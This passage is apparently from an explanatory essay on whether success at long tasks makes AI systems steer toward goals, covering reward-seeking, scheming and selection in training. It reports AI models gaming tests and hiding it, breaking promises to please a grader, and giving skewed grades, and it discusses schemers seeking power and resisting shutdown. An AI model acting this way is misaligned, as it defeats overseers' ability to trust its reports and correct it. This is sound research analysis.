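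This works because we had two candidates in mind and knew where they differed. Elhadad (2026), in *GRAIL*, shows that software can often identify a goal from a list, even when the behavior is systematically biased. The method learns from examples how an agent behaves when it pursues each candidate, then checks which pattern fits best. It can't find a target that isn't on the list. Methods like this can also fail if a system conceals its target. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) infers goals from the paths that simulated agents take. It assumes that the agents follow nearly the shortest route, and warns that paths would no longer indicate goals if the agents took adversarial routes.

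Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a system's target is harder to identify from its behavior if we don't know how competent the system is. A chess program that always plays the best move could be trying to win and choosing well, or trying to lose and choosing as badly as possible. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are about equally simple. The paper is about inferring what humans want, but the argument applies to any fixed policy. Both explanations imply the same move in every position, so the ambiguity doesn't affect predictions about the current program. It becomes serious if developers improve the program's planning without changing its target, because a program that was trying to lose would then play very differently.

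### How far past behavior predicts new behavior

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out what an observer can conclude about an AI under favorable assumptions. They assumed that the observer knows the AI's target, that the AI always takes the decision it expects to serve that target best, and that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where the observer has watched it.

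Even then, the AI can be unpredictable in a new environment. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Treatment A works for 40 percent of patients and treatment B for 60 percent. The AI then sees patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure constant. The existing data fit two accounts of how the treatments work. Under one account, A would help 20 percent of the new patients and B would help 80 percent. Under the other, A would help 80 percent and B only 40 percent. The AI could have learned either account, so we can't predict from its record which treatment it will choose.

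In other cases an observer can make a prediction from the record. Bellot and colleagues derive a condition, which can be checked from the data, under which the AI will definitely not take a certain decision. This condition is easier to satisfy if the new circumstances were already common in the old environment. Data from several environments also help. But if the observer knows that something about the patients' blood pressure will change but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision.

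For a trained system, the hardest assumption to justify is that we know the target. If the AI has learned to pursue some proxy, and we know nothing about how the proxy relates to the target we had in mind, we can't use its past behavior to predict its choices in the new environment. If we can assume that the two usually agree, we can again place some limits on its behavior, though looser ones.

With animals, we can make a good guess at the target. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the example of a dog near unattended food. Since we know that dogs want food, we can work out what the dog believes from its behavior. With language models, we are often unsure about both the goals and the beliefs, and many combinations of the two fit the same behavior.

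The reply to Rajcic and Søgaard therefore succeeds where the new conditions are close to ones observers have already seen, or differ from them in known ways. It is weakest in the highest-stakes cases. Evaluators can let an agent edit the tests in a practice job, but they can't safely give it a real opportunity to take over the systems people depend on, and a simulation may differ from the real thing in ways that affect the agent's behavior. Someone who argues that such an agent is dangerous can either find out which target it has or show that nearly all the targets that fit its record would lead it to take the same harmful steps.

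## Why would success at hard tasks bring wantlike behavior?

An observer who can't tell which target an agent has may still have good reason to think it has one. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a reason that depends only on what the agent can do. Language models at the time were poor at long tasks, such as large engineering projects or a series of novels with lots of foreshadowing. They also showed few signs of wanting anything, which some people took as a reason to worry less about AI. Soares replied that the poor performance and the lack of wantlike behavior were more or less the same fact. He thought that if models became good at long tasks, they would also behave more as if they wanted things, and that any other result would be a contradiction, or at least an extreme surprise.

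### Why long tasks require steering

Soares was writing about tasks with a long horizon, meaning that the outcome lies far in the future. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Success at a long task means bringing about an outcome that would be very unlikely to happen by itself.
2. Things that nobody foresaw will get in the way.
3. There are too many possible surprises for anyone to plan a response to each one in advance.
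4. The system therefore has to work out its responses along the way, and they have to keep leading back toward the same outcome.
5. A system that does this reliably is steering toward that outcome.

Soares had defended step 3 in an earlier online discussion, using the example of biology experiments. A complete plan would have to specify what to do after every possible result. With 20 experiments and ten possible results each, the plan would need 10²⁰ branches, but a scientist who interprets the results as they arrive has to deal with only 20 results. Some results might also require a new theory, so the planner would have to develop theories for results that never occur.

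Step 4 matters because even a slight tendency to wander off target is likely to ruin a long task. If a task has 50 obstacles and a system has a 95 percent chance of returning to its original target after each one, it will still be on target at the end only about 8 percent of the time (0.95⁵⁰). If the chance is 99.9 percent, it will be on target about 95 percent of the time.

Soares illustrates wantlike behavior with a blender, an example he credits to Yudkowsky. Nobody would say an ordinary blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start to talk as though it had goals. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense". He treats it as a matter of degree and makes no claim about whether anything inside an AI resembles human desire.

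Soares said that his point seemed almost tautological, and one commenter tried to show that, if so, little follows from it. If a system reaches an outcome with probability p, the events that defeat it can have a combined probability of at most 1 − p, but this doesn't tell us which events those are. A system that succeeds 99 percent of the time has to cope with common obstacles, yet it could fail every time someone deliberately interferes, if this happens in only one task in a thousand. To conclude that it would also get around people, we must also assume that its skill with ordinary obstacles carries over to human interference.

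Soares makes a separate claim, which he says he supports with even less argument. An AI has to pursue some target to do well on long tasks, but that target need not be the one its developers trained it on or the one a user asked for. He compares this to human evolution. Aliens watching early humans might have concluded that humans were trying to have as many descendants as possible. Birth control later showed that they had been after other things, such as good meals and friends, which used to go along with having descendants. Soares expects an AI's target to be a similar tangle of things that went along with success in training. If so, people who try to correct or shut down the AI would be one more obstacle to reaching that target.

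A commenter doubted that the aliens would have been fooled if they had paid close attention, since an Egyptian medical papyrus from around 1850 BCE contains recipes for contraceptives. This is a fair point about the analogy, and mildly encouraging, because an AI whose real target differs from the intended one may show small signs of the difference before it can act on it on a large scale.

### What "wants" and "aims" mean

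In the title of his essay, Soares says only that ability "correlates" with wanting. He and Yudkowsky make a stronger claim in the third chapter of their 2025 book. In their supplement to the chapter, they write that building AIs that can do sufficiently impressive things will tend to cause them to want things. Such an AI would anticipate obstacles, adapt to changes and stay "focused, targeted, and driven".

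A driver who has memorized a list of turns does as well as one who has learned the map, until a road is closed. Then the first driver is stuck, while the second finds another way to the same address. Training that includes enough closed roads will favor systems like the second driver, because no list of turns covers every closure.

In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, and that AI companies are deliberately building agents because customers and investors want them. Longer tasks require an AI to take more initiative. They cite METR, an organization which found that the length of tasks AI systems can complete was growing exponentially. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* makes a similar argument, using the example of an AI that has to bring about a future in which a cancer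 cure is printed on a particular piece of paper.

None of this depends on AIs being like people. In *Will AIs have human-like emotions?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "probably not", and say that a language model's skill at imitating humans would be a foolish reason to conclude that it has wants. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, they repeat the claim about unintended targets, predicting that a smart and persistent AI would steer toward something that seems pointless and alien to us and cause human extinction as a side effect.

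Karnofsky uses the word "aim" because he hopes it sounds less human than "goal" or "motivation". By his definition, an AI aims at a state of the world if it selects its calculations, choices and plans to reach that state. He expects AIs to have aims because he assumes that developers will keep pushing for systems that figure out whatever it takes to get a result, instead of repeating the same procedure. He adds that the aim may be unintended. For example, an assistant that shops for a TV might really be aiming for a high satisfaction score from its user.

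| Version | What the system does | Why we should expect it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soares: it "wants" an outcome | It brings about the outcome from many starting points and despite obstacles | Long tasks involve obstacles that nobody can plan for |
| Yudkowsky and Soares: it "wants" an outcome | It reliably steers toward the outcome and stays driven | Training an AI to do impressive things tends to produce this behavior |
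| Karnofsky: it "aims" at an outcome | It selects its choices and plans to reach the outcome | Developers push for whatever gets results |

Soares defines wanting by what happens in the world, while Karnofsky defines aiming by how the system chooses. A planner that always fails would therefore aim at its target without wanting it in Soares's sense. A system that always succeeded through well-tuned reflexes would want the outcome in that sense but not aim at it. Anyone who expects long tasks to require planning will expect a system that succeeds at them to do both.

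### Christiano's objection

The driver who has learned the map can cope with closed roads on the way to any address in town. So we can't infer from that skill where the driver wants to go, or whether a passenger could name a different address. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, made this objection in the discussion under Soares's essay.

Suppose people ask a system what to do to get as much X as possible, and its answers are good. It might be steering toward X, or it might just be good at working out what different actions lead to. Christiano's test is to ask the same system how to get as much Y as possible. If the system serves Y equally well, then its skill at getting X was never a commitment to X. We can write the difference as follows, where U is the target in the prompt and E[U | a] is how much of U to expect after action a:

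- A retargetable system chooses the action a that maximizes E[U | a], for whatever U the prompt names.
- A system with a fixed target V chooses the action a that maximizes E[V | a], whatever the prompt names.

The two systems behave alike whenever doing what the prompt asks also serves V. When it doesn't, only the system with the fixed target has a reason to work against the person who wrote the prompt.

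Christiano added that language-model agents could already get around obstacles in 2023, and that nobody disputed it. If this is what "wanting" means, then people can control what a system wants by changing its prompt. But arguments about AI risk rely on people being unable to control what an AI wants, and unable to test it. He thought that Soares's argument combined two claims:

- If people use an AI to achieve a long-horizon task, the overall system by definition wanted to achieve it.
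- If an AI wants something, it will undermine people's tests and safety measures.

The first claim is true if wanting means getting around obstacles to whatever goal the prompt sets. The second is plausible only if the AI has a target that its users can't change. Christiano called the combination a sleight of hand, because it persuades mostly by switching between these two meanings of wanting. He explained that when people said language models had turned out not to want things, they meant that the models did not seem to have preferences about their own training, or preferences that stayed coherent over time, so pointing out that models get around obstacles doesn't answer them.

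Christiano does expect more powerful systems to want things, but for a different reason. A system that gets high reward in many contexts is likely to want reward, or something that consistently goes along with it. He thinks this depends on general competence more than on the length of tasks.

### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, replied that a model with the right prompt and training does want things, especially when it runs as an agent. He saw wanting as a spectrum and expected future systems to be further along it. He agreed with Christiano that arguments about AI risk depend on people's inability to notice and control what an AI wants, but he thought this inability should not be part of the definition of wanting. He treated whether long tasks require wanting as a separate question from how visible and controllable the wants will be.

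Kokotajlo's usage is clearer, and it matches the meaning of "steering" in this topic. A retargetable agent steers while it works on a task, even if someone could give it a different task tomorrow. But his reply concedes the most important part of Christiano's objection. It makes control a separate question, which success at long tasks doesn't answer, so the argument for danger needs further evidence.

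Another participant in the discussion defended Soares differently. A commenter had said that someone could plan how to destroy the world without wanting to, because their only goal would be to answer Christiano's question. The participant replied that people usually answer questions to serve other goals, and that an AI good enough at answering hard and varied questions would probably have goals too, with "answer questions" unlikely to be the main one. This is a good reply to anyone who says that skill requires no target at all. The claim about the main goal is much weaker, because it is a prediction about what training produces and the participant gives no reason to believe it.

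### Could an oracle do the work instead?

Several readers asked why anyone would need an agent. An oracle, an AI that only answers questions, could design a fusion power plant, plan how to get the materials and advise on managing the project, and people would do the rest.

Soares had already argued that an oracle faced with a hard enough problem could respond in only four ways:

- It finds no plan.
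- It runs out of memory or time.
- It gives a plan that involves running some other reasoner as events unfold.
- It asks for a constant stream of observations and returns one small action at a time, which people usually can't interpret.

The first two are useless. In the third, the safety of the plan depends on the other reasoner, and in the fourth, people and the oracle together behave like an agent. Soares compares this to chess, where no program can give you all your moves before the game begins.

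Others in that discussion tested how far a written plan could go by asking whether a perfect chess book could help a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. One pointed out that even if each of Carlsen's moves in a 40-move game were 98 percent predictable, the whole game would follow the book only about 45 percent of the time (0.98⁴⁰). But others thought a book might teach simple principles that nobody has discovered yet. Soares also allowed that some important problems may not be chaotic enough for his argument to apply. For example, a huge amount of fast trial and error might be enough to cure cancer.

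His fourth case is the most important, because people can ask for one action at a time and check each one. A commenter imagined an AI that works on a six-month project while a human reviews each hour of its actions and rates how well they seem to serve the project. Training would then reward the AI for actions that look good to the reviewer, not for the result six months later. The AI might come to want only to produce an hour of work that the reviewer likes. The whole system would pursue a long-term outcome although no part of it did, and the commenter thought that corporations often work like this. Someone replied that a corporation's employees do want to satisfy their bosses, but that want has a short horizon, so it supports the commenter's point.

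This arrangement could still produce misleading work, since an action can look good to a reviewer without being good. It might also be slower or less capable than training on final results, though nobody in the discussion could say by how much. But it shows that the loop around a model can steer outcomes even when the model itself steers toward nothing beyond the next hour.

### What would count as evidence?

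Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, said he saw no reason to accept Soares's reasoning without predictions that could prove it wrong, and he offered predictions of his own. He gave a 70 percent chance that by December 1, 2025, AIs would write novels that blinded judges preferred at least half the time to a random novel from a typical American bookstore. He was 85 percent confident that, if this happened, AIs about as tool-like as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, could do it. Together, these predictions imply about a 60 percent chance that AIs would write such novels without becoming noticeably more wantlike.

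Turner's prediction is hard to score, even though its deadline has passed, because it is unclear how to tell whether a system is "tool-like". One reader pointed out that people disagreed about this part of the prediction and that Turner had not said how to measure it. Another thought that measuring it would take substantial new science. This problem counts against Soares at least as much as against Turner, because without a way to tell whether a system is still only a tool, nobody can check the claim that tools can't do long tasks.

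Christiano also asked for an example of a task that AIs could not do before they became wantlike. He suspected that people would still be making Soares's argument after AI had made research ten times faster. Someone answered with a test Soares had proposed elsewhere, which was to train a model only on pre-1990 text and see whether it could come up with certain later ideas about how to give an AI good goals. This would test original thinking well, but a model could pass without steering toward anything after it had answered.

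Christiano's question suggests a more direct test. Researchers could give the same agent many different, even opposite, tasks and look for outcomes that it brings about in all of them without being asked. If they found none, the agent's steering would appear to come from its prompts. An outcome that kept recurring might be the agent's own target.

### Byrnes's three ways out

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks that Soares was right but that the point is obvious and doesn't show that we are doomed. In his review of the essay, he describes two reactions to the observation that language models don't try hard to accomplish long-term goals by themselves. People who worry about AI are relieved, while people in the technology industry are disappointed and are trying to fix it. If the industry succeeds, the people who worry about AI will lose this reason for relief.

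Byrnes then describes three ways in which an AI could pursue a long-term goal, or people could do without one that does, and still avoid catastrophe:

- **Competing wants.** An AI could want to finish a project and also want to act with integrity, as many people do. If the second want is strong enough, it wins when the two conflict.
- **A want with limits.** Developers could build the want so that turning against people would not seem good to the AI, even in new situations. Byrnes thinks that this is sound in principle, but he is skeptical about whether the best-known method, which rewards an AI for its process instead of its results, would work in practice.
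- **Restraint.** People could decide not to build AIs that accomplish long-term goals autonomously, and keep humans involved in the work, despite the economic pressure to do otherwise.

The first way out directly challenges the inference from steering to danger. An AI can be excellent at getting around obstacles and still treat some of them as limits to respect, much as Thorstad could use more money but would not rob a bank. Soares's argument shows that an AI that gave up at every obstacle would fail at long tasks, but not that an AI has to overcome every obstacle, because most tasks can be done without overcoming the ones that people put there on purpose. The difficulty is getting the limits to hold when a task can't be done without crossing them, and this argument doesn't establish how hard that would be.

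### Fortnow's criticism

In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the theoretical computer scientist Lance Fortnow rejects talk of wanting altogether. He describes a computer as a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of any device that follows instructions, and says such a machine has no desires. Its behavior can still be too complicated for us to understand. He cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can tell from a program's code what its output will be like. But he warns against treating our failure to understand a program as evidence that it has desires. If an AI seems to pursue goals, he says, this is a property of its training and not evidence of "independent agency".

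One of Fortnow's readers asked whether human brains do anything fundamentally different from computation. If they don't, following simple instructions at one level is compatible with having goals at another. Yudkowsky and Soares could also reply that they don't claim what Fortnow denies, since their definition of wanting covers only behavior and they warn against assuming that an AI will work like a stereotypical machine. Even if training fully explains why an AI steers toward some outcome, the AI is no less likely to reach it. Rice's theorem may even count against Fortnow, because if we can't tell from the code what a program will do, we have more reason to study its behavior.

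Fortnow's objection to the book's later chapters is stronger. The third chapter says that we can reason about AI as though it had wants. According to Fortnow, the later chapters "go all in" and treat a superintelligent AI as having preferences and acting in its own interest. This is close to Christiano's complaint. The behavioral definition supports the claim that an AI will keep pursuing a target, but not that it has interests of its own that it would defend. Fortnow worries more about people misusing AI or trusting it too much. Both are also dangers from a retargetable system, since it will steer toward whatever its user names.

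### What survives now that agents finish day-long tasks

By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. To do so, they have to return to the task after each failed test, missing file or wrong guess about how the code works. Soares's basic prediction, that ability at longer tasks would arrive together with steering that looks more like wanting, was therefore right. People can no longer reassure themselves that language models don't steer.

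The same agents also support Christiano's side. Their targets often come from prompts, and the same model can repair a database one day and design a game the next. Working toward an outcome for a day evidently doesn't require a target that lasts longer than the day. Soares could answer that a large engineering project takes much longer than a day. He would then need to explain why greater length should make the target harder for people to change, since an agent can reread a written description of its task on the hundredth day as easily as on the first.

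People often drop goals without resisting too. A commenter on the essay compared many human goals to an apple pie business, which forms when there is money in pies and closes when there isn't, without trying to keep itself going forever. Someone else objected that the owners' deeper goals, such as money and status, last much longer. Both may be true of an AI agent, which could give up each task easily while steering toward something else throughout.

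There is some evidence that prompts don't fully determine what models steer toward. On programming tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model from the AI company Anthropic, sometimes wrote code that returned the exact values the tests expected instead of solving the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares note that neither users nor developers had asked for this, and that users reported it sometimes hid the cheating.

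*Book Review*, a review of their book in the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, describes a quite different case, in which Anthropic had models grade transcripts and told them that a negative grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author. The models gave positive grades about 74 percent of the time. When told instead that a positive grade would lead to punishment, they gave the same transcripts positive grades only 3 percent of the time. The reviewer concludes that the models were steering by the consequences they anticipated, which is "not yet a goal". The task was to grade, so the models apparently already had the tendency to spare the author. This looks like one of Byrnes's competing wants, and a fairly kind one, but it made the grades useless.

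Changing the prompt also helps only if someone does it in time. An agent with broad permissions and a badly chosen task could do serious damage in a day, even if it would have accepted a new task at any point. So the argument still supports concern about how an agent may steer outcomes during a task, but it does not establish that agents have lasting targets of their own. For that, someone would have to find a target that stays the same when the prompts change, or show that training tends to produce one.

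## Does training select for steering, whatever the mechanism?

Reinforcement learning scores a model's behavior, regardless of the computation behind it. If steering earns a high score, training will strengthen whatever computation produced it, even if nobody knows what that computation is. This may answer Christiano, who thought that agents might just be good at reaching whatever target the prompt names. If pursuing one particular target earned high scores in nearly every task, training might build that target into the model, and a new prompt would not remove it.

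### The behavioral selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) works this idea out in detail. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, meaning any computation inside a model that influences its actions and that training can strengthen or weaken. For example, a robot might have a pattern that makes it reach for any trash in the middle of its view. A pattern has a lot of influence if removing it would greatly change the model's actions in many situations.

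Selection then works as follows:

1. A pattern makes a certain action more likely in some situation.
2. The action has consequences, and the training process gives them a score.
3. If the score is high, training makes the action more likely in similar situations by strengthening the patterns that led to it.
4. Those patterns have more influence on what the model does next, including after its release.

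Over many rounds of training, the patterns that stay influential are the ones whose effects led training to strengthen them. None of them has to represent the score or aim at it. If trainers reward a robot for picking up trash, that reward is enough to strengthen the pattern that makes it grab trash.

Mallen and Shlegeris draw this as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Their example is a coding agent. Its reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model, which is a second model that judges the work. In outline, the graph runs:

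actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence after release → long-term effects

To predict how well a pattern will do, one can work out which actions it would cause and trace their effects to see how much influence the pattern would gain. This is often simpler when the pattern pursues some outcome, because a pattern that competently pursues anything correlated with influence will usually gain influence itself.

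The shortcut can fail. Suppose the training system also copies each reward into a log file, and a pattern pursues high numbers in that file. If the only way to raise them is to pass more tests, the pattern will earn reward and gain influence. If it can edit the file directly, it will raise the numbers without gaining influence. So how well a pattern does in training can depend on which actions it can take.

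Mallen and Shlegeris call a pattern a "motivation" if it favors actions that it "believes" will lead to a certain result. They use both words only to describe how inputs relate to outputs, without claiming that anything inside the model resembles a motive or a belief. One of their examples of a motivation is that code should have a closing bracket after an opening one. As with MEG, any behavior fits the definition if the "result" can be the action itself. They see this as an advantage because it lets them describe habits and long-term plans in the same terms. But it also means training could select for a motivation without selecting for steering.

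### Three kinds of pattern that score well

In this simplified graph, three kinds of pattern can all earn the highest possible reward:

| Pattern | What it pursues | Likely behavior after release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, the influence that reward brings, or something closely tied to them | Keeps doing what earns reward or keeps the model in use |
| Schemer | A long-term outcome that it can bring about only if it gains influence | Tries to gain long-term power |
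| Kludge | A mixture of narrow things, such as passing tests in one kind of task and pleasing the reward model in another | Depends on the mixture, and may look much like its behavior in training |

A reward-seeker is the best-known kind of fitness-seeker. Fitness-seekers and schemers clearly steer, because each pursues one target across many situations. A kludge may not steer toward anything beyond its current task, and some of its parts may be simple rules, such as not editing the tests when a certain warning appears. All three can behave identically throughout training and differently afterward.

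Training may not favor what the developers wanted. Suppose one of the tests has a mistake that makes correct programs fail. Training will then favor an agent that writes whatever the tests accept over one that writes a correct program, even if the instructions ask for a correct program. Mallen and Shlegeris note that developers can reduce this pressure by fixing the rewards. They can also change the instructions to match what the rewards favor, so that an agent doesn't have to disobey to score well.

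### Why varied training may favor general patterns

A kludge of narrow habits needs a new habit for each new kind of task. If a model has no narrow habit for a task, but a general pattern such as "do what will earn reward" leads to a good answer, training strengthens that pattern. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to the way language models learn general rules of language instead of memorizing every text.

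An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a model trains in 20 environments, each a kind of task with its own scoring. The general pattern starts with a weight of 0.001, and all 20 environments reinforce it on each pass through training. A local pattern starts with a weight of 0.1, but only one environment reinforces it. Each reinforcement multiplies a pattern's weight by 1.1.

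On each pass, the general pattern grows by a factor of 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, while the local one grows by 1.1. After two passes, the general pattern has a weight of 0.045 and the local one 0.121. After three, the weights are 0.304 and 0.133, so the general pattern has overtaken a rival that started 100 times stronger. The number of environments makes a large difference:

| Number of environments | Pass on which the general pattern overtakes |
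| --- | --- |
| 1 | Never |
| 2 | 49th |
| 5 | 13th |
| 20 | 3rd |

These results depend heavily on the assumption that reinforcement in one environment counts fully in all the others. If it counted only a tenth as much elsewhere, the general pattern would need 26 passes with 20 environments. The illustration also assumes that the two patterns earn equally good scores and neither improves with practice.

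*Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay on the dynamics of reinforcement learning, drops the last two assumptions. Its toy model sorts a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about how to get reward and those that don't. In each environment:

expected reward = p × r + (1 − p) × l

- p is the probability that an attempt is reward-seeking.
- r is the average reward of the reward-seeking attempts, or the "reward-seeking skill".
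- l is the average reward of the other attempts, or the "local skill".

Suppose a model seeks reward in 1% of its attempts (p = 0.01), and reward-seeking earns 0.6 on average (r) while the local skill earns 0.4 (l). The expected reward is then 0.402. Training raises p whenever r is greater than l, because more reward-seeking would increase the expected reward. But r and l also change during training, and each skill improves faster the more the model uses it. At the start, the model practices the local skill in 99 out of 100 attempts. If l catches up with r while p is still tiny, training stops favoring reward-seeking, which may then never become common.

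In a single environment, reward-seeking can therefore beat the local skill either by starting ahead, if the local skill is slow to catch up, or by starting level and improving faster.

Training in more environments favors reward-seeking if reward-seeking learned in one environment carries over to others better than skills specific to that environment do. The essay defines the critical diversity as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking dominates by the end of training. In its simulations, the critical diversity was higher when the starting probability of reward-seeking was lower, and the relationship was roughly a straight line with both on logarithmic scales. So even a very rare tendency could come to dominate if the training were varied enough.

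The essay warns against taking the details of its toy model seriously. For instance, the toy model assumes that when an AI gets better at a task without seeking reward, it doesn't also get better at that task when it seeks reward. If it did, training would select for reward-seeking more easily. One commenter raised the opposite concern, that if reward-seeking depends on local skill in every environment, it may not be worth learning, because the AI could just improve the local skill.

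Another commenter imagined an AI trained to make a user healthier, with a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. It might set its own reward to the maximum, force the user to exercise all day, or suggest helpful exercise routines. The essay's author replied that even the helpful version could be a reward-seeker. The toy model is about when reasoning about reward becomes common, so it doesn't show whether the resulting behavior is harmful.

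### An equation from evolutionary biology

The behavioral selection model also implies that training can spread traits nobody meant to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, made this precise. They showed that the change in a trait follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average value of a trait changes under natural selection. For a trait that we can recognize from a model's output, the equation is:

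ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

- ΔT is the change in the average level of the trait after one training step.
- s is how strongly a particular output shows the trait.
- ω is the output's new probability divided by its old one.
- Cov is the covariance, which is positive if outputs with more of the trait tend to become more likely.

Suppose that 20 percent of a model's answers agree with a mistaken user. If a training step multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.2 and of the others by 0.95, the covariance between agreement and the multiplier is 0.04, and the share of agreeing answers rises to 24 percent. This can happen even if the reward wasn't based on agreement, as long as the agreeing answers tended to score well for some other reason.

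Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model trained to answer arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint from a user, and the hints were right 10 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the version of the training. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The equation closely tracked how the influence of wrong hints changed during training. This shows that the equation can account for the spread of a trait, though being swayed by wrong hints is very different from steering outcomes.

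Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several organizations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, goes further toward explaining why traits spread. Its framework, trait selection decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. The aim is to find which pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the root cause. The measurements also help researchers compare and test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

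### Changing what a model believes about its grader

It is hard to tell whether real training has produced reward-seeking, because a model that pursues a high score behaves just like one that serves its users as long as the scoring rewards what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its work. The researchers studied several checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies saved at different stages of training, from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

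The researchers made two copies of a checkpoint and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, textbooks and memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred one style of code and users who preferred another. For the second copy, the preferences were the other way round. The researchers then gave both copies the same tasks and calculated:

grader gap = how often a copy uses a style when the grader prefers it − how often it does so when the users prefer it

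If the first rate were 70 percent and the second 30 percent, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that followed its users would have a negative gap.

The researchers chose this design partly because, in early tests that changed the model's beliefs about only one party, the model often inferred that others wanted the same thing. They avoided stating the grader's preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognize the statement as a test. The documents described only what graders and people preferred, not what AI models did, so the model couldn't simply copy behavior it had read about.

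Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favor trended upward during training, whether the opposing party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the researchers set two of those other parties against each other, the gap between them changed comparatively little. So the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to preferences in general.

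The researchers also tested something more serious than coding style. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, but it could complete the task only by using the tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded completing tasks and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
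| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later checkpoint had already broken the promise about 87 percent of the time before it saw any of the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to be dishonest. The other copy changed much more, becoming almost completely honest after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. This is less reassuring than if the model had come to value honesty, because its honesty apparently depended on what it expected the grader to reward.

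This is decent evidence that training produced something like a target. Learning about a grader should change how a model codes if it is steering toward a high score, but not if it only has fixed coding habits. In one case, a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader, and answered 4. The researchers picked this example because it was so clear, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

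They also checked the method on models whose targets they knew. They trained three versions of an open model from OpenAI, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target each time. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), reports another check on models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on tests. One of these models had an average grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. A second model changed much less, which matched Redwood's view that it had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

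The results are limited to a few kinds of tasks, mostly coding, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so the released model may have behaved differently. The method also can't distinguish a model that pursues a high score for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else. Although the later checkpoint would use a restricted tool to get the grader's approval, the experiment doesn't show how many other obstacles it would overcome.

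Redwood Research's 2026 essay *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* also gives a mixed description of current systems. They often take unintended steps to score well. For example, they may cheat on programming tests, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, or play down problems in their work. The essay describes this behavior as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like fitness-seeking.

### Why the highest-scoring pattern may not win

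Reinforcement learning starts with a model that has already learned to predict a huge amount of human writing, and Mallen and Shlegeris think this earlier learning still has a substantial influence on how the model behaves afterward. They compare training to updating a belief on new evidence. A hypothesis that was very unlikely to begin with may still be unlikely after some evidence in its favor. Similarly, a pattern that scores well may lose if it was rare at the start, because training doesn't try every possible pattern and keep the best.

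A low starting weight only delays the general pattern in the illustration with 20 environments, but in "Physics of RL" it can decide the outcome, because local skills improve during the delay. Geodesic, a group that studies models before they undergo reinforcement learning, describes a related "rich-get-richer" effect in *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*. These effects give developers a reason to work on a model's tendencies before heavy reinforcement learning begins.

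Other starting advantages are harder to assess, and they favor different outcomes. A single target that applies everywhere may be simpler to represent than a kludge, which would favor fitness-seekers and schemers. There are many more possible long-term targets than ways to seek reward, which might favor schemers. But a schemer has to reason that scoring well will serve its long-term target, while a reward-seeker can skip that step. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that a schemer needs a way to recognize when to stop seeking reward. If this ability never affects what the model does in training, it may degrade, leaving a fitness-seeker. Nobody knows how to weigh these considerations, so a confident prediction that training will produce schemers isn't justified.

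Training also can't reinforce something that a model never does. In Soubki and colleagues' equation, if no output shows a trait, the covariance is zero and the trait can't spread. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models probably finish training without discovering some of the ways they could have cheated. A model might also try a crude trick early on, lose reward for it, and never come across a subtler version that would have worked. If early accidents like this shape much of what a model learns, the behavioral selection model will predict the result poorly.

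Finally, developers choose which models to release. They can run what Mallen and Shlegeris call "honest tests", truthfully offering a model a high reward for harmful or useless behavior. A pure reward-seeker should take the offer, even if it knows the developers will then retrain it. This selects against reward-seeking, which reward alone would not do.

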